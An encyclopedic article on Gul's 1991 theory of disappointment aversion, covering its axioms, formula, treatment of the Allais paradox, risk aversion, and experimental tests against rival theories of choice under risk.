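# Gul's theory of disappointment aversion

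## The problem before 1991: expected utility, the Allais choices and the first answers

Disappointment aversion is a theory of choice under risk that the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991. It adds one parameter, β, to expected utility, the standard theory of such choices. When β is positive, outcomes worse than the value of the gamble itself get extra weight. This allows for the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that many people make but that expected utility rules out. In *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020) count the theory among the best-known alternatives to expected utility and attribute its popularity to its intuitive idea and single extra parameter.

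### Expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7 is a lottery, and so is $50 for certain, a list with a single entry. A utility function, u, gives each outcome its worth to the person choosing. Under expected utility, a person values a lottery that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on at

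V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and chooses the lottery with the largest V.

The formula goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 wanted to explain why nobody would pay much to play the St. Petersburg game. In the version in Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* (1990), someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, doubling each time. The average payoff is infinite, but the game need not be worth much to a person who gets less utility from each further dollar than from the one before. The sure outcome a person finds exactly as good as a lottery is called their certainty equivalent for that lottery. Machina calculates that the certainty equivalent of this game is about $9 for a person with $50,000 and a logarithmic u. Anyone who gets less utility from each further dollar has a certainty equivalent below the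 average payoff of every risky lottery, which economists call risk aversion.

Economists took up Bernoulli's formula in earnest only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that it follows from a few axioms about preference. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) gives one version with three axioms, called ordering, continuity and independence. Ordering means that a person can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons never run in a circle. Continuity means that if q is better than r and r is better than s, some mixture of q and s is exactly as good as r. Independence has most of the empirical content, and most rival theories relax it.

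Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries, p and q, with a third, s, in the same proportion never changes which of the two is preferred. Mixing p with s in the proportion 25 to 75 means taking a 25% chance of playing p and a 75% chance of playing s, then multiplying the probabilities through to get a single lottery. Machina gives the usual defence in terms of a biased coin. You choose p or q before the toss, and you get your choice if the coin lands heads and s if it lands tails. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then you face p against q just as you would have without the coin, so you should choose the same way.

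### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to expected utility. His prizes were in francs. The standard version now uses dollars and has two choices: the sure million against the mixed gamble, and the 11% ticket against the 10% ticket.

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 0 | 1 | 0 |
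| Mixed gamble | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 11% ticket | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10% ticket | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Many people take the sure million and then take the 10% ticket. Each choice seems sensible on its own. A 1% risk of getting nothing looks bad next to a guaranteed $1 million, whereas 10% and 11% look similar and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

No utility function fits both. Only differences in utility matter, so one can set u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, and write a for u($1 million). Taking the sure million over the mixed gamble requires

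a > 0.89a + 0.10, that is, 0.11a > 0.10, or a > 10/11.

Taking the 10% ticket over the 11% ticket requires

0.10 > 0.11a, or a < 10/11.

Splitting each lottery into an 89% part and an 11% part shows why the choices conflict with independence. In the 89% part, the sure million and the mixed gamble both pay $1 million, and the two tickets both pay nothing. In the 11% part, both choices are between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A person who obeys independence ignores the 89% part and so chooses the same way both times.

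Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made the common pair of choices when he first saw the problem, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Machina, however, cites three experiments, from 1968 and 1974, in which subjects read written arguments for and against the expected utility position; none found a predominant net swing towards it. The effect also appears with smaller sums. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, reports an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 80% of 95 respondents preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, while 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The winning probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of their values in the first. More than half of the respondents made both choices and so violated independence.

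Allais held that the coin argument proves nothing about whether violating independence is a mistake. He argued that people judge a lottery as a whole and that splitting it into stages destroys that whole, since a certain payoff is no longer certain once it depends on a coin toss. Fishburn mostly agrees, but he finds independence attractive again when the payoff really does come about in the stages the argument describes, and this qualification seems right.

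### The probability triangle

A diagram makes it easier to see how much of the independence axiom a theory has to give up. Each lottery over the three Allais prizes is a point, with the probability of winning nothing on the horizontal axis and the probability of winning $5 million on the vertical axis. The remaining probability is the chance of winning $1 million. The lotteries fill a triangle with the sure $1 million at its lower left corner, and a person who likes more money prefers to move up and to the left.

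An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. Under expected utility, with the scale used above, the curve for value k consists of the points where

a(1 − p₀ − p₅) + p₅ = k,

p₀ being the chance of nothing and p₅ the chance of $5 million. This is a straight line with slope a/(1 − a). Since k does not appear in the slope, all the lines are parallel. Now the mixed gamble lies 0.01 to the right of the sure million and 0.10 above it, and the 10% ticket lies 0.01 to the right of the 11% ticket and 0.10 above it. Both steps have slope 10. If the indifference lines are steeper than 10 (which happens when a exceeds 10/11), both steps are for the worse, and if the lines are flatter, both are for the better. The usual choices need steep curves near the sure million and flatter ones near the lower right corner, where the tickets lie. Machina's name for this pattern is "fanning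 out".

The geometry follows from independence itself. Take two equally good lotteries and join them by a segment. Mixing both with the same third lottery shrinks the segment towards that lottery's point without turning it, and independence keeps the two ends equally good. Repeated everywhere, this makes the curves parallel. To get curves that are merely straight, a weaker rule is enough. Betweenness is the rule that a probability mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as each:

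if p ~ q, then p ~ λp + (1 − λ)q ~ q for every λ between 0 and 1,

where ~ stands for "exactly as good as". The mixtures of p and q are precisely the points on the segment between them, so the whole segment belongs to one indifference curve. Independence implies betweenness (let the third lottery be q itself), but betweenness leaves each line free to have its own slope, provided no two lines cross inside the triangle. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a person who obeys it as neutral towards mixing: tossing a coin between two equally good lotteries neither helps nor hurts.

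### Three answers by 1990

From the late 1970s, theorists proposed a series of alternatives to expected utility. According to Starmer, most of them kept ordering and continuity, as well as monotonicity, the principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery. They differed in what they replaced independence with.

Weighted utility, which Chew Soo Hong developed from 1979, first with Kenneth MacCrimmon, stays closest to the old formula. Each outcome has a weight w(x) as well as a value v(x), and the lottery is worth the weighted average

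V = Σ p(x)w(x)v(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

If the weights are all equal, they cancel and the theory reduces to expected utility. One of Fishburn's examples, after rescaling, gives $0, $3,000 and $5,000 the values 0, 4 and 5 and the weights 2, 3 and 4. A sure $3,000 and a two-thirds chance of $5,000 are then both worth 4. If both chances of winning are halved, the half chance of $3,000 is worth 2.4 and the one-third chance of $5,000 is worth 2.5. The person now prefers the chance at the larger prize, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents tended to. In the triangle, the indifference curves are straight lines that would all meet at one point outside it if extended.

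That common meeting point is a strong restriction, and Fishburn, who had helped develop the theory, gives an example that violates it. Suppose someone is indifferent between the status quo and an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. The same person is indifferent between an even chance of winning $2,000 or nothing and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000. They are also indifferent between an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing and a gamble with a 70% chance of losing $1,000 and a 30% chance of winning $2,000. None of these preferences looks foolish, but weighted utility requires the 80% and the 70% to be equal.

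Eddie Dekel in 1986, and Chew in work of the same period, dropped the restriction and studied all preferences that satisfy betweenness together with the usual background axioms. Dekel showed that the value of a lottery is then the number V that solves

V = Σ p(x)k(x, V),

where k is a utility function that may change with V. The unknown stands on both sides, so the formula is implicit: one has to solve an equation for each lottery. It does explain the picture, though. Among all lotteries of the same value, k is the same function and the equation is linear in the probabilities, hence a straight line; at another value k may differ, and the slope with it. The price of this generality is that a whole family of utility functions takes the place of one. Gul's theory belongs to this class and cuts the family down to a single u and β.

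Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, gives up betweenness as well. Its starting point is the notion that people misweight probabilities, for instance by making too much of a 1% chance. Doing this outcome by outcome leads to trouble. If two separate 1% chances together count for more than one 2% chance, a person will value a 2% chance of $100 below a 1% chance of $100 plus a 1% chance of $99.99, and so pick the plainly worse lottery. Quiggin's remedy was to distort cumulative probabilities. In the notation of Sarver (2024), in *Responses to Puzzles*, one lists the outcomes from worst to best and gives outcome i the weight

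πᵢ = φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁),

with π₁ = φ(p₁) for the worst outcome, where φ is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1. The lottery is worth Σ πᵢu(xᵢ). An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, and if φ(p) = p the theory reduces to expected utility. Sarver illustrates it with φ(p) = √p. In the Allais problem this φ turns the 1% chance of nothing in the mixed gamble into a weight of 0.10, whereas the extra 1% chance of nothing in the 10% ticket adds only about 0.005 to a weight that is already 0.94. The usual pair of choices then needs a to lie between about 0.34 and 0.91, which is easy to satisfy.

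The indifference curves of rank-dependent utility generally bend. Fishburn objected to the theory's central axiom, which concerns averages of certainty equivalents and which he thought had little intuitive appeal. Given the four amounts −$1,000, $0, $2,000 and $2,002, someone might value an even chance of the two lowest at −$300 and an even chance of the two highest at $2,001, and then value an even chance of −$300 or $2,001 at $600. If −$1,000 is paired with $2,000 and $0 with $2,002, the same person might value the pairs at $200 and $900, and an even chance of those two at $450. Rank-dependent utility requires the final values, here $600 and $450, to be equal, and it is hard to see why a careful person's should be. Fishburn also cites experimental evidence against straight indifference curves, and later experimenters studied that question at length.

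### Disappointment as a motive

All three theories can fit the Allais choices, but their formulas don't explain why anyone would choose that way. Machina's intuition is that what would have happened otherwise affects how people view what does happen. If a coin lands heads, someone who would have won a great deal on tails has already had bad luck and may not want to bear any more risk, while someone who would have won nothing on tails may be more willing to gamble.

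Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, built a theory on this feeling. He observed that a person may be much happier winning $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest prize. In his best-known example, your boss gives you a $5,000 bonus. You are delighted if you expected nothing and disappointed if you expected $10,000. Bell called the pleasant counterpart of disappointment "elation". The summary of the 1988 reprint adds that a person may swap an even chance of $0 or $2,000 for a sure $950, more to remove any possibility of disappointment than because of the diminishing value of money. The $50 given up in expected value is then a premium for avoiding that possibility.

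Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, arrived at a similar model independently. A person forms an expectation about a lottery, and an outcome below or above it takes something from, or adds something to, the utility of the outcome itself. As Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, restate it, the value of a lottery X is

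U(X) = E[u(X)] + E[D(u(X) − E[u(X)])].

E stands for the average over outcomes, and D is an increasing function with D(0) = 0. The person measures each outcome against the lottery's own expected utility.

The model's predictions depend on the shape of D. If D is proportional to the gap, disappointments and elations average out to zero and expected utility returns. Suppose instead that large gaps hurt or please more than proportionally, with D equal to the square of the gap and negative for shortfalls. Let a = 0.9, so that an expected utility maximizer would choose the mixed gamble and the 10% ticket. The mixed gamble has an expected utility of 0.901, and winning nothing would fall short by that whole amount. This possible disappointment lowers the gamble's value to about 0.894, below the 0.9 of the sure million, which cannot disappoint. The tickets have an expected utility of only about 0.1,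 so losing disappoints little compared with how much winning pleases, and the 10% ticket is still worth more than the 11% ticket, 0.172 against 0.161. The model thus produces the Allais pair for a reason that people recognize in themselves.

Economists nevertheless made little use of either model, and Chauveau and Nalpas suspect this was because the models lacked axioms. An experimenter can test an axiom such as independence or betweenness by offering people lotteries, without knowing their utility functions. The formula of Loomes and Sugden contains two unknown functions, u and D, and even the expectation inside it depends on u, so it is hard to say which choices would refute the model. The model also allows violations of betweenness. For the version with a concave D, Chauveau and Nalpas prove that two equally good lotteries satisfy betweenness only if they also have the same expected utility;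 otherwise, mixing them changes the expectation and therefore every disappointment.

A complete theory has to explain where the anticipated payoff comes from, but Bell took it as given, according to *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment* (Gollier and Muermann, 2009). If people could choose what to anticipate, they would all expect the worst, since that would remove every chance of disappointment without any drawback. Gul took the anticipated payoff to be the lottery's certainty equivalent, which a person's own preferences determine, and derived the resulting formula from axioms about choice.

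## Gul's 1991 theory: axioms, formula and the Allais choices

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, started from preferences to avoid an apparent circularity in using the certainty equivalent as the reference point. A lottery's value depends on which outcomes disappoint, which in turn depends on its value. But if someone can rank a lottery against sure amounts of money, that ranking already determines which of its outcomes are better than the lottery and which are worse.

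### Splitting a lottery

Suppose a ticket pays nothing with probability 0.2, $50 with probability 0.3 and $100 with probability 0.5, and a person finds it exactly as good as a sure $53.33, which is their certainty equivalent. For this person $100 is elating, while $50 and nothing are disappointing. The ticket is then equivalent to a coin toss between a sure $100 and a poorer ticket that pays nothing with probability 0.4 and $50 with probability 0.6. A more cautious person with a certainty equivalent of $45 would count $50 as elating too, and so would split the ticket differently.

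Gul's term for such a split is an elation/disappointment decomposition. In Sarver's notation it is

p = αq + (1 − α)r,

where every outcome of q is at least as good as p itself and every outcome of r is at most as good. The number α is the probability of elation, here 0.5. An outcome exactly as good as the lottery may go into either part, or partly into each.

### The axioms

Gul kept the ordering and continuity axioms and the assumption that more money is better. His two distinctive axioms are Weak Independence and Symmetry. Routledge and Zin (2003), in *Generalized Disappointment Aversion and Asset Prices*, restate both with an added parameter, which equals 1 in Gul's case.

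Weak Independence concerns two lotteries, p₁ and p₂, of which p₁ is at least as good. Mixing both with a sure outcome x in the same proportion preserves this ranking, provided that one can write

p₁ = αq₁ + (1 − α)r₁ and p₂ = αq₂ + (1 − α)r₂

with the same α, and that these splits are still correct after the mixing. In plain words, the two lotteries must carry the same total probability of disappointment, and adding x must not turn any of their disappointing outcomes into elating ones or the reverse. The axiom places no restriction on other mixtures.

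The Allais problem shows what difference this makes. In both choices, the 11% part offers the same pair, a sure $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Suppose a person prefers the sure $1 million in that pair. If the 89% part also pays $1 million, winning nothing is still disappointing and $5 million is still elating. The sure $1 million is as good as itself, so 1/11 of its probability can be counted as disappointing to match the other lottery. The axiom applies, and the person must find the sure $1 million at least as good as the other gamble. If the 89% part pays nothing, a prize of $1 million is far better than the 11% ticket that offers it, so all of its probability is elating and the matching split is no longer correct. The axiom then doesn't apply, and the person may rank the tickets either way.

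Betweenness does not need an axiom of its own, because in Gul's case it follows from the others, as Routledge and Zin point out.

Symmetry concerns lotteries whose outcomes would all be elating in a mixture with the worst possible prize, and all disappointing in a mixture with the best one. If p₁ is preferred to p₂ when each is mixed with the worst prize, it must also be preferred when each is mixed with the best. As a result, the same utility function applies above and below the certainty equivalent. Routledge and Zin prove that without Symmetry, a second increasing function may measure shortfalls below the certainty equivalent. Symmetry makes that function a rescaling of u, leaving only one number to determine.

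None of these axioms is about disliking disappointment, and together they allow a person to be averse to disappointment, indifferent to it or drawn to the chance of elation. Bellini, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles*, observe that in Gul's theory the attitude to disappointment is only a consequence of the unequal weights in the formula.

### The formula

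Gul's representation theorem states that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there are a continuous, increasing u and a number β greater than −1 such that the value of each lottery is

V(p) = γ(α) Σ q(x)u(x) + (1 − γ(α)) Σ r(x)u(x),

where

γ(α) = α / (1 + (1 − α)β).

The two sums are the expected utilities of the elating and disappointing parts, and γ(α) replaces the true probability of elation. For the ticket above, if u is the amount of money and β = 1, then γ(0.5) = 1/3. The elating part is worth 100 and the disappointing part 30, so the ticket is worth (1/3 × 100) + (2/3 × 30) = 53.33, compared with its average payoff of 65.

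This version presupposes the split, which depends on the value. To get an equation for the value itself, note that αq(x) is just p(x) for an elating outcome, and (1 − α)r(x) is p(x) for a disappointing one. Substituting, and writing v for the value, gives

v = [Σ₊ p(x)u(x) + (1 + β) Σ₋ p(x)u(x)] / [1 + β Σ₋ p(x)],

where Σ₊ runs over outcomes with u(x) > v and Σ₋ over those with u(x) ≤ v. Each disappointing outcome counts 1 + β times, and the denominator rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Multiplying out gives a third form, which Sarver uses to bring out the disappointment:

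v = Σ p(x)u(x) − β Σ₋ p(x)(v − u(x)).

This is expected utility minus β times the average shortfall. Since v is on both sides, we guess which outcomes disappoint, solve for v and check the guess. If we counted the $50 as elating, the ticket's value would be 65/1.2 = 54.17. That is more than 50, so the $50 would in fact disappoint and the guess would be wrong.

Only one guess can succeed, up to ties. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show this most clearly by rewriting the equation as a balance:

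expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment.

Expected elation is the average amount by which utility exceeds v, counting any shortfall as zero, and expected disappointment is the average shortfall, counting any excess as zero. As v rises from the lowest utility in the lottery to the highest, expected elation falls continuously to zero while expected disappointment rises continuously from zero. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one v. This requires β > −1, since otherwise the right-hand side would not rise.

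If β = 0, then γ(α) = α, the shortfall term disappears and v is expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that a person's preferences determine β uniquely and determine u up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Changing the unit of utility rescales v and every shortfall together, so β stays the same. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007) say in *Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method* that, once u is known, a single indifference is enough to find β. For example, if a person is indifferent between an outcome whose utility is halfway between those of two others and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of the better one and a 1/3 chance of the worse, then γ(2/3) = 1/2 and β = 1.

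### Solving the Allais problem

Keep the scale u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, and let β = 1 and u($1 million) = 0.87. The sure million cannot disappoint and is worth 0.870. In the mixed gamble only the 1% chance of nothing disappoints, so

v = (0.89 × 0.87 + 0.10) / (1 + 0.01) = 0.8743 / 1.01 ≈ 0.866.

The $1 million prize, at 0.87, is just above this and therefore counts as elating, as assumed. The person takes the sure million. For the tickets,

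10% ticket: 0.10 / (1 + 0.90) ≈ 0.0526
11% ticket: 0.11 × 0.87 / (1 + 0.89) ≈ 0.0506

and the person takes the 10% ticket.

An expected utility maximizer with the same u would take the riskier option both times, gaining 0.0043 in expected utility each time. But the penalty for disappointment differs between the two choices. In the mixed gamble, a 1% chance of falling short by 0.866 carries a penalty of about 0.0087, twice the gain. Both tickets usually disappoint, but only slightly because expectations are low, and the 10% ticket's penalty exceeds the other's by only about 0.0023, which is less than the gain.

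The value 0.87 is not a lucky choice. With β = 1, both common choices follow whenever u($1 million) lies between about 0.833 and 0.904. For other values of β, the sure million wins if u($1 million) is above

10 / (11 + β),

and the 10% ticket wins if it is below

(10/11) × (1 + 0.89β) / (1 + 0.90β).

At β = 0, the expected-utility case, both bounds equal 10/11, so the two Allais choices contradict each other. The lower bound is below the upper one exactly when β(1 + β) > 0, which for β > −1 means β > 0. At β = 2 the range is wider, from about 0.769 to 0.903. When β is negative, the only possible reversal is the uncommon one, choosing the mixed gamble and the 11% ticket. This result is an instance of Gul's general theorem, which identifies Allais-type behaviour with positive β.

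### Indifference lines that fan both ways

In the probability triangle the theory gives straight indifference lines, as betweenness requires, but their slope depends on the value v. Write a for u($1 million). On lines worth less than the sure million, only winning nothing disappoints, and rearranging the formula gives

slope = (a + βv) / (1 − a).

With positive β the slope increases with v, so the lines fan out as lotteries improve. On lines worth more than the sure million, winning $1 million is a disappointment too, and the slope becomes

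(1 + β)a / (1 + βv − (1 + β)a),

which decreases with v. The lines fan in. At the worst and best corners the slope is a/(1 − a), as under expected utility, and on the line through the sure million it is 1 + β times as great.

With a = 0.87 and β = 1, the slope starts at about 6.7, rises to 13.4 and falls back to 6.7. The step from the safer to the riskier Allais option has a slope of 10, so the person refuses it near the sure million and accepts it near the tickets. They also accept it near the top of the triangle, for example when the 89% part pays $5 million. The choice is then between an 89% chance of $5 million with $1 million otherwise, worth about 0.974, and a 99% chance of $5 million with nothing otherwise, worth about 0.980. The person now accepts the 1% chance of nothing that they refused when the alternative was a sure million, because $1 million has become a disappointment.

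Fanning out across the whole triangle would rule this out. According to Starmer, Gul and William Neilson proposed models with mixed fanning in response to evidence that behaviour is more complex than fanning out alone implies. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt consider the mixed pattern common and count it in favour of Gul's theory.

### Risk aversion

Under expected utility, a person dislikes risk only because u is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility. Gul's theory adds a second reason, disappointment aversion. He showed that a risk-averse person must have both a concave u and a β of at least zero, so risk aversion implies disappointment aversion. Risk aversion here has its strong sense, a dislike of any change that moves outcomes further apart without altering the average payoff. The shape of u always affects how a person judges such a change, but β matters only when the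 outcomes involved fall on both sides of the certainty equivalent.

The converse does not hold, because a person with positive β and a convex u may welcome extra spread among the elating outcomes. Valuing every gamble below its average payoff is a weaker requirement than disliking all extra spread, and a person with a slightly convex u can meet it. If β = 1, it is enough that u is never more than twice as steep in one place as in another.

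In Gul's theory, if two people have the same u, the one with the larger β is more risk averse. To compare people with different u, he generalized the Arrow-Pratt measure, −u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how sharply u bends at x. Someone with both a larger β and a u that bends more sharply everywhere is more risk averse. If one person has the larger β and the other has the more sharply bending u, which of them is more risk averse can depend on the size of the bet.

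A fair coin flip for $10 shows why. With linear u and β = 1, its value is

v = (0.5 × 10 − 2 × 0.5 × 10) / (1 + 0.5) = −3.33.

The person would pay $3.33 to avoid a bet whose average payoff is zero. For a stake of s dollars and any β, the person would pay βs/(2 + β), which shrinks only in proportion to the stake. Economists call this first-order risk aversion. Under expected utility with a smooth u, the amount a person would pay to avoid a small bet shrinks roughly with the square of the stake. The table compares this person with an expected utility maximizer who has $100 and a logarithmic u.

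| Fair coin flip | Cost with linear u and β = 1 | Cost with logarithmic u and β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ±$1 | $0.33 | $0.005 |
| ±$10 | $3.33 | $0.50 |
| ±$80 | $26.67 | $40.00 |

Gul's theory bears on a problem that Matthew Rabin raised in 2000. Under expected utility, noticeable caution over modest stakes implies absurd caution over large ones. In Gul's theory, a person with linear u and β = 1 turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, yet accepts an even chance of losing $10,000 or winning anything over $20,000. Sarver considers theories of this type an answer to Rabin, but adds that most people find it incomplete because nobody faces a small bet in isolation.

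The objection is strong here. If a person already faces a fair coin flip for $1,000, worth −$333.33 to them, and an independent flip for $10 is added, the four results are gains of $1,010 and $990 and losses of the same amounts. The small flip changes outcomes only within the elating part and within the disappointing part. The value therefore stays at −$333.33, and the small bet, worth −$3.33 on its own, no longer lowers it. Routledge and Zin make the same point about financial markets. First-order risk aversion in Gul's theory applies to gambles close to certainty, and people who own risky assets do not start close to certainty.

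### Tiny chances of huge prizes

The formula also determines how a person should treat very long shots. Let a lottery give a prize of utility U with probability p and otherwise an outcome of utility 0. Only the outcome of 0 disappoints, so the lottery is worth

pU / (1 + β(1 − p)).

To match a sure outcome of utility s, the prize must have a utility of s(1 + β(1 − p))/p, compared with s/p under expected utility. A positive β therefore raises the required utility, but by a factor of less than 1 + β, however small p is. For a one-in-a-million chance, the prize must have a million times the utility of the sure outcome when β = 0, and slightly less than two million times when β = 1.

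So if u has no upper limit, some prize is always large enough to make even a tiny chance of winning it better than any given sure thing. The St. Petersburg game is the extreme case. With linear u, expected elation is infinite for any finite v, while expected disappointment can never exceed v. No finite v balances the two, because multiplying disappointment by a fixed β still leaves it finite. Bernoulli's logarithmic u gives the original game a finite value, but if the prizes are raised until their utilities are 1, 2, 4 and so on, there is again no finite v that works. The same problem can arise with any unbounded u.

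Gul's theory avoids the difficulty only because his lotteries have finitely many prizes, all from a bounded range of money. A continuous u has a maximum on such a range, so the advantage of a chance p of the best prize, over getting the worst prize for certain, goes to zero as p does. Expected utility also avoids the difficulty when prizes are bounded in the same way.

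## Tests and criticisms from 1994 on

Experimenters can check two consequences of Gul's theory without assuming a particular utility function. A mixture of two equally good lotteries must be exactly as good as each of them, and a person's β must be the same in every lottery. Most of the evidence goes against both, although the theory has often fitted people's choices better than expected utility theory.

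### Betweenness

Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, found widespread violations of betweenness and ruled out circular preferences as the cause. The violations were less systematic when a mixture of two lotteries was presented in compound form, as a chance of playing one and otherwise the other. Gul's theory, like expected utility, treats a two-stage lottery and the equivalent single-stage lottery as the same, but people evidently do not always do so.

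Camerer and Ho also fitted Gul's theory to data from nine studies, along with two variants of expected utility that weight probabilities nonlinearly. All three have one more parameter than expected utility, and all three fitted much better than it did. Gul's theory can fit better despite the violations of betweenness because both theories imply betweenness, but only Gul's allows for the Allais choices.

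Some of the violations may be mistakes, since a person who is close to indifference may choose one way today and the other way tomorrow. According to Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in 2006 that random errors could explain most of the violations observed until then. The other early results they list are mixed. John Hey and Chris Orme found in 1994 that Gul's theory fitted their data poorly, with positive estimates of β for some people and negative ones for others. In 2002 Andrea Morone and Ulrich Schmidt found that it predicted buying and selling prices for lotteries better than expected utility and several of its rivals.

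Error is harder to blame for a more recent result. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, recruited 2,102 people online and relied mainly on the amounts they stated, because comparisons of choices can mislead when people make errors. With the numbers of one of their examples, the three questions would be:

- What prize makes a 90% chance of winning it as good as a sure $27?
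- What prize makes a 9% chance of winning it, with a 90% chance of $27 and a 1% chance of nothing, as good as a sure $27?
- What prize makes a 9% chance of winning it as good as a 10% chance of $27?

The gamble in the second question mixes the gamble in the first with the sure $27, so betweenness requires the first two answers to be equal. If β is positive, Gul's formula also makes both larger than the third. Across 20 combinations of probabilities, McGranaghan and colleagues found a robust attraction to mixtures, meaning that a smaller prize was enough in the second question than in the first. Over much of the range, the average third answer lay between the other two, an order that no value of β produces.

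Near the classic Allais probabilities, the averages looked more like Gul's prediction, with both effects in the usual direction and little attraction to mixtures. People also differed widely, and the most common individual pattern accounted for only 15% of observations. Gul's theory may therefore fit some people, or some lotteries, much better than the overall result suggests.

The same method also casts some doubt on the evidence for a positive β. Kahneman and Tversky's $3,000 and $4,000 lotteries are an example of the common ratio effect, in which people become more willing to gamble when all the winning probabilities shrink in proportion. Gul attributes this effect to disappointment aversion. But in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind among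 900 participants. The 2026 experiment did find one, though it was modest and disappeared when the probabilities shrank only a little.

### Is β constant?

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt measured β several times for each person. They used data from two earlier experiments, one in which 40 French economics students chose between sums of money and one in which 51 Spanish students chose between numbers of life-years.

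Their method, known as the tradeoff method, measures u first. Suppose a student has a 2/3 chance of 1,000 francs (about €150) and otherwise gets 500 francs. If the 500 francs drop to nothing, how much must the larger prize rise to make up for it? Call the answer x₁, and ask the same question again with x₁ in place of the 1,000 francs to get x₂, and so on up to x₆. Each rise makes up for the same sacrifice at the same probability, so

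γ(2/3)[u(xⱼ₊₁) − u(xⱼ)] = [1 − γ(2/3)][u(500) − u(0)].

The right-hand side is the same at every step, so the amounts are equally spaced in utility whatever β is. If the starting amount x₀ has utility 0 and x₆ has utility 1, then xⱼ has utility j/6.

The second stage finds the probability pⱼ at which the student is indifferent between xⱼ for certain and a gamble that pays x₆ with probability pⱼ and x₀ otherwise. Then γ(pⱼ) = j/6, and

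β = (pⱼ − γ(pⱼ)) / [γ(pⱼ)(1 − pⱼ)].

The five amounts x₁ to x₅ give five estimates of β, which should agree apart from random error. For life-years, the students compared medical treatments. In the second stage, they were asked for a number of years, with the probability fixed at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt dropped two of the 51 students from this part.

The estimates did not agree. The table shows the share of students with a positive β.

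| Chance of the better outcome | Gains | Losses | Life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 37.5% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Second | 57.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| Middle | 75% | 40% | 74.5% |
| Fourth | 90% | 52.5% | 83.7% |
| Highest | 97.5% | 72.5% | 91.3% |

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt rejected a constant β at p < 0.001 in all three domains, and therefore also expected utility, in which β is always zero. They suggest that failure disappoints people more when success was likely, because they were counting on it. The questions about losses and life-years were hypothetical, and an error in measuring u affects every later estimate of β. But the same rise in β appeared under two procedures and with real stakes for some of the gains, so it is hard to dismiss.

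In Gul's theory, the better prize in a two-prize lottery has the weight γ(p), where p is its probability. If the disappointment aversion parameter β is positive, this weight is below p at every probability between 0 and 1, and if β is negative, it is always above p. Many experiments, however, have found that people overweight small chances of the better prize and underweight large ones. Giving a 5% chance a weight of 10% implies a β of about −0.53, while giving a 90% chance a weight of 75% implies a β of 2. A single β can therefore explain either the appeal of long shots or the appeal of certainty, but not both in the same person.

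Of the other disappointment theories that Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only Loomes and Sugden's implies that disappointment aversion rises with the chance of success. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt also tried letting β grow exponentially with that chance, which requires a second parameter. This version fitted the data on losses and life-years well, but fitted the data on gains less well.

### Comparisons with rival theories

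Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, had 177 undergraduates and about 95 MBA students each make 100 choices between two lotteries. The lotteries involved gains, losses or both, and each student received the result of one randomly selected choice. The theories they compared included cumulative prospect theory, which combines rank-dependent weights with separate treatment of gains and losses. The table gives results for the undergraduates' pooled choices. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

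| Theory | Choices predicted correctly | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 71% | −10,818 |
| Gul's theory | 72% | −10,722 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 73% | −10,456 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 76% | −10,936 |

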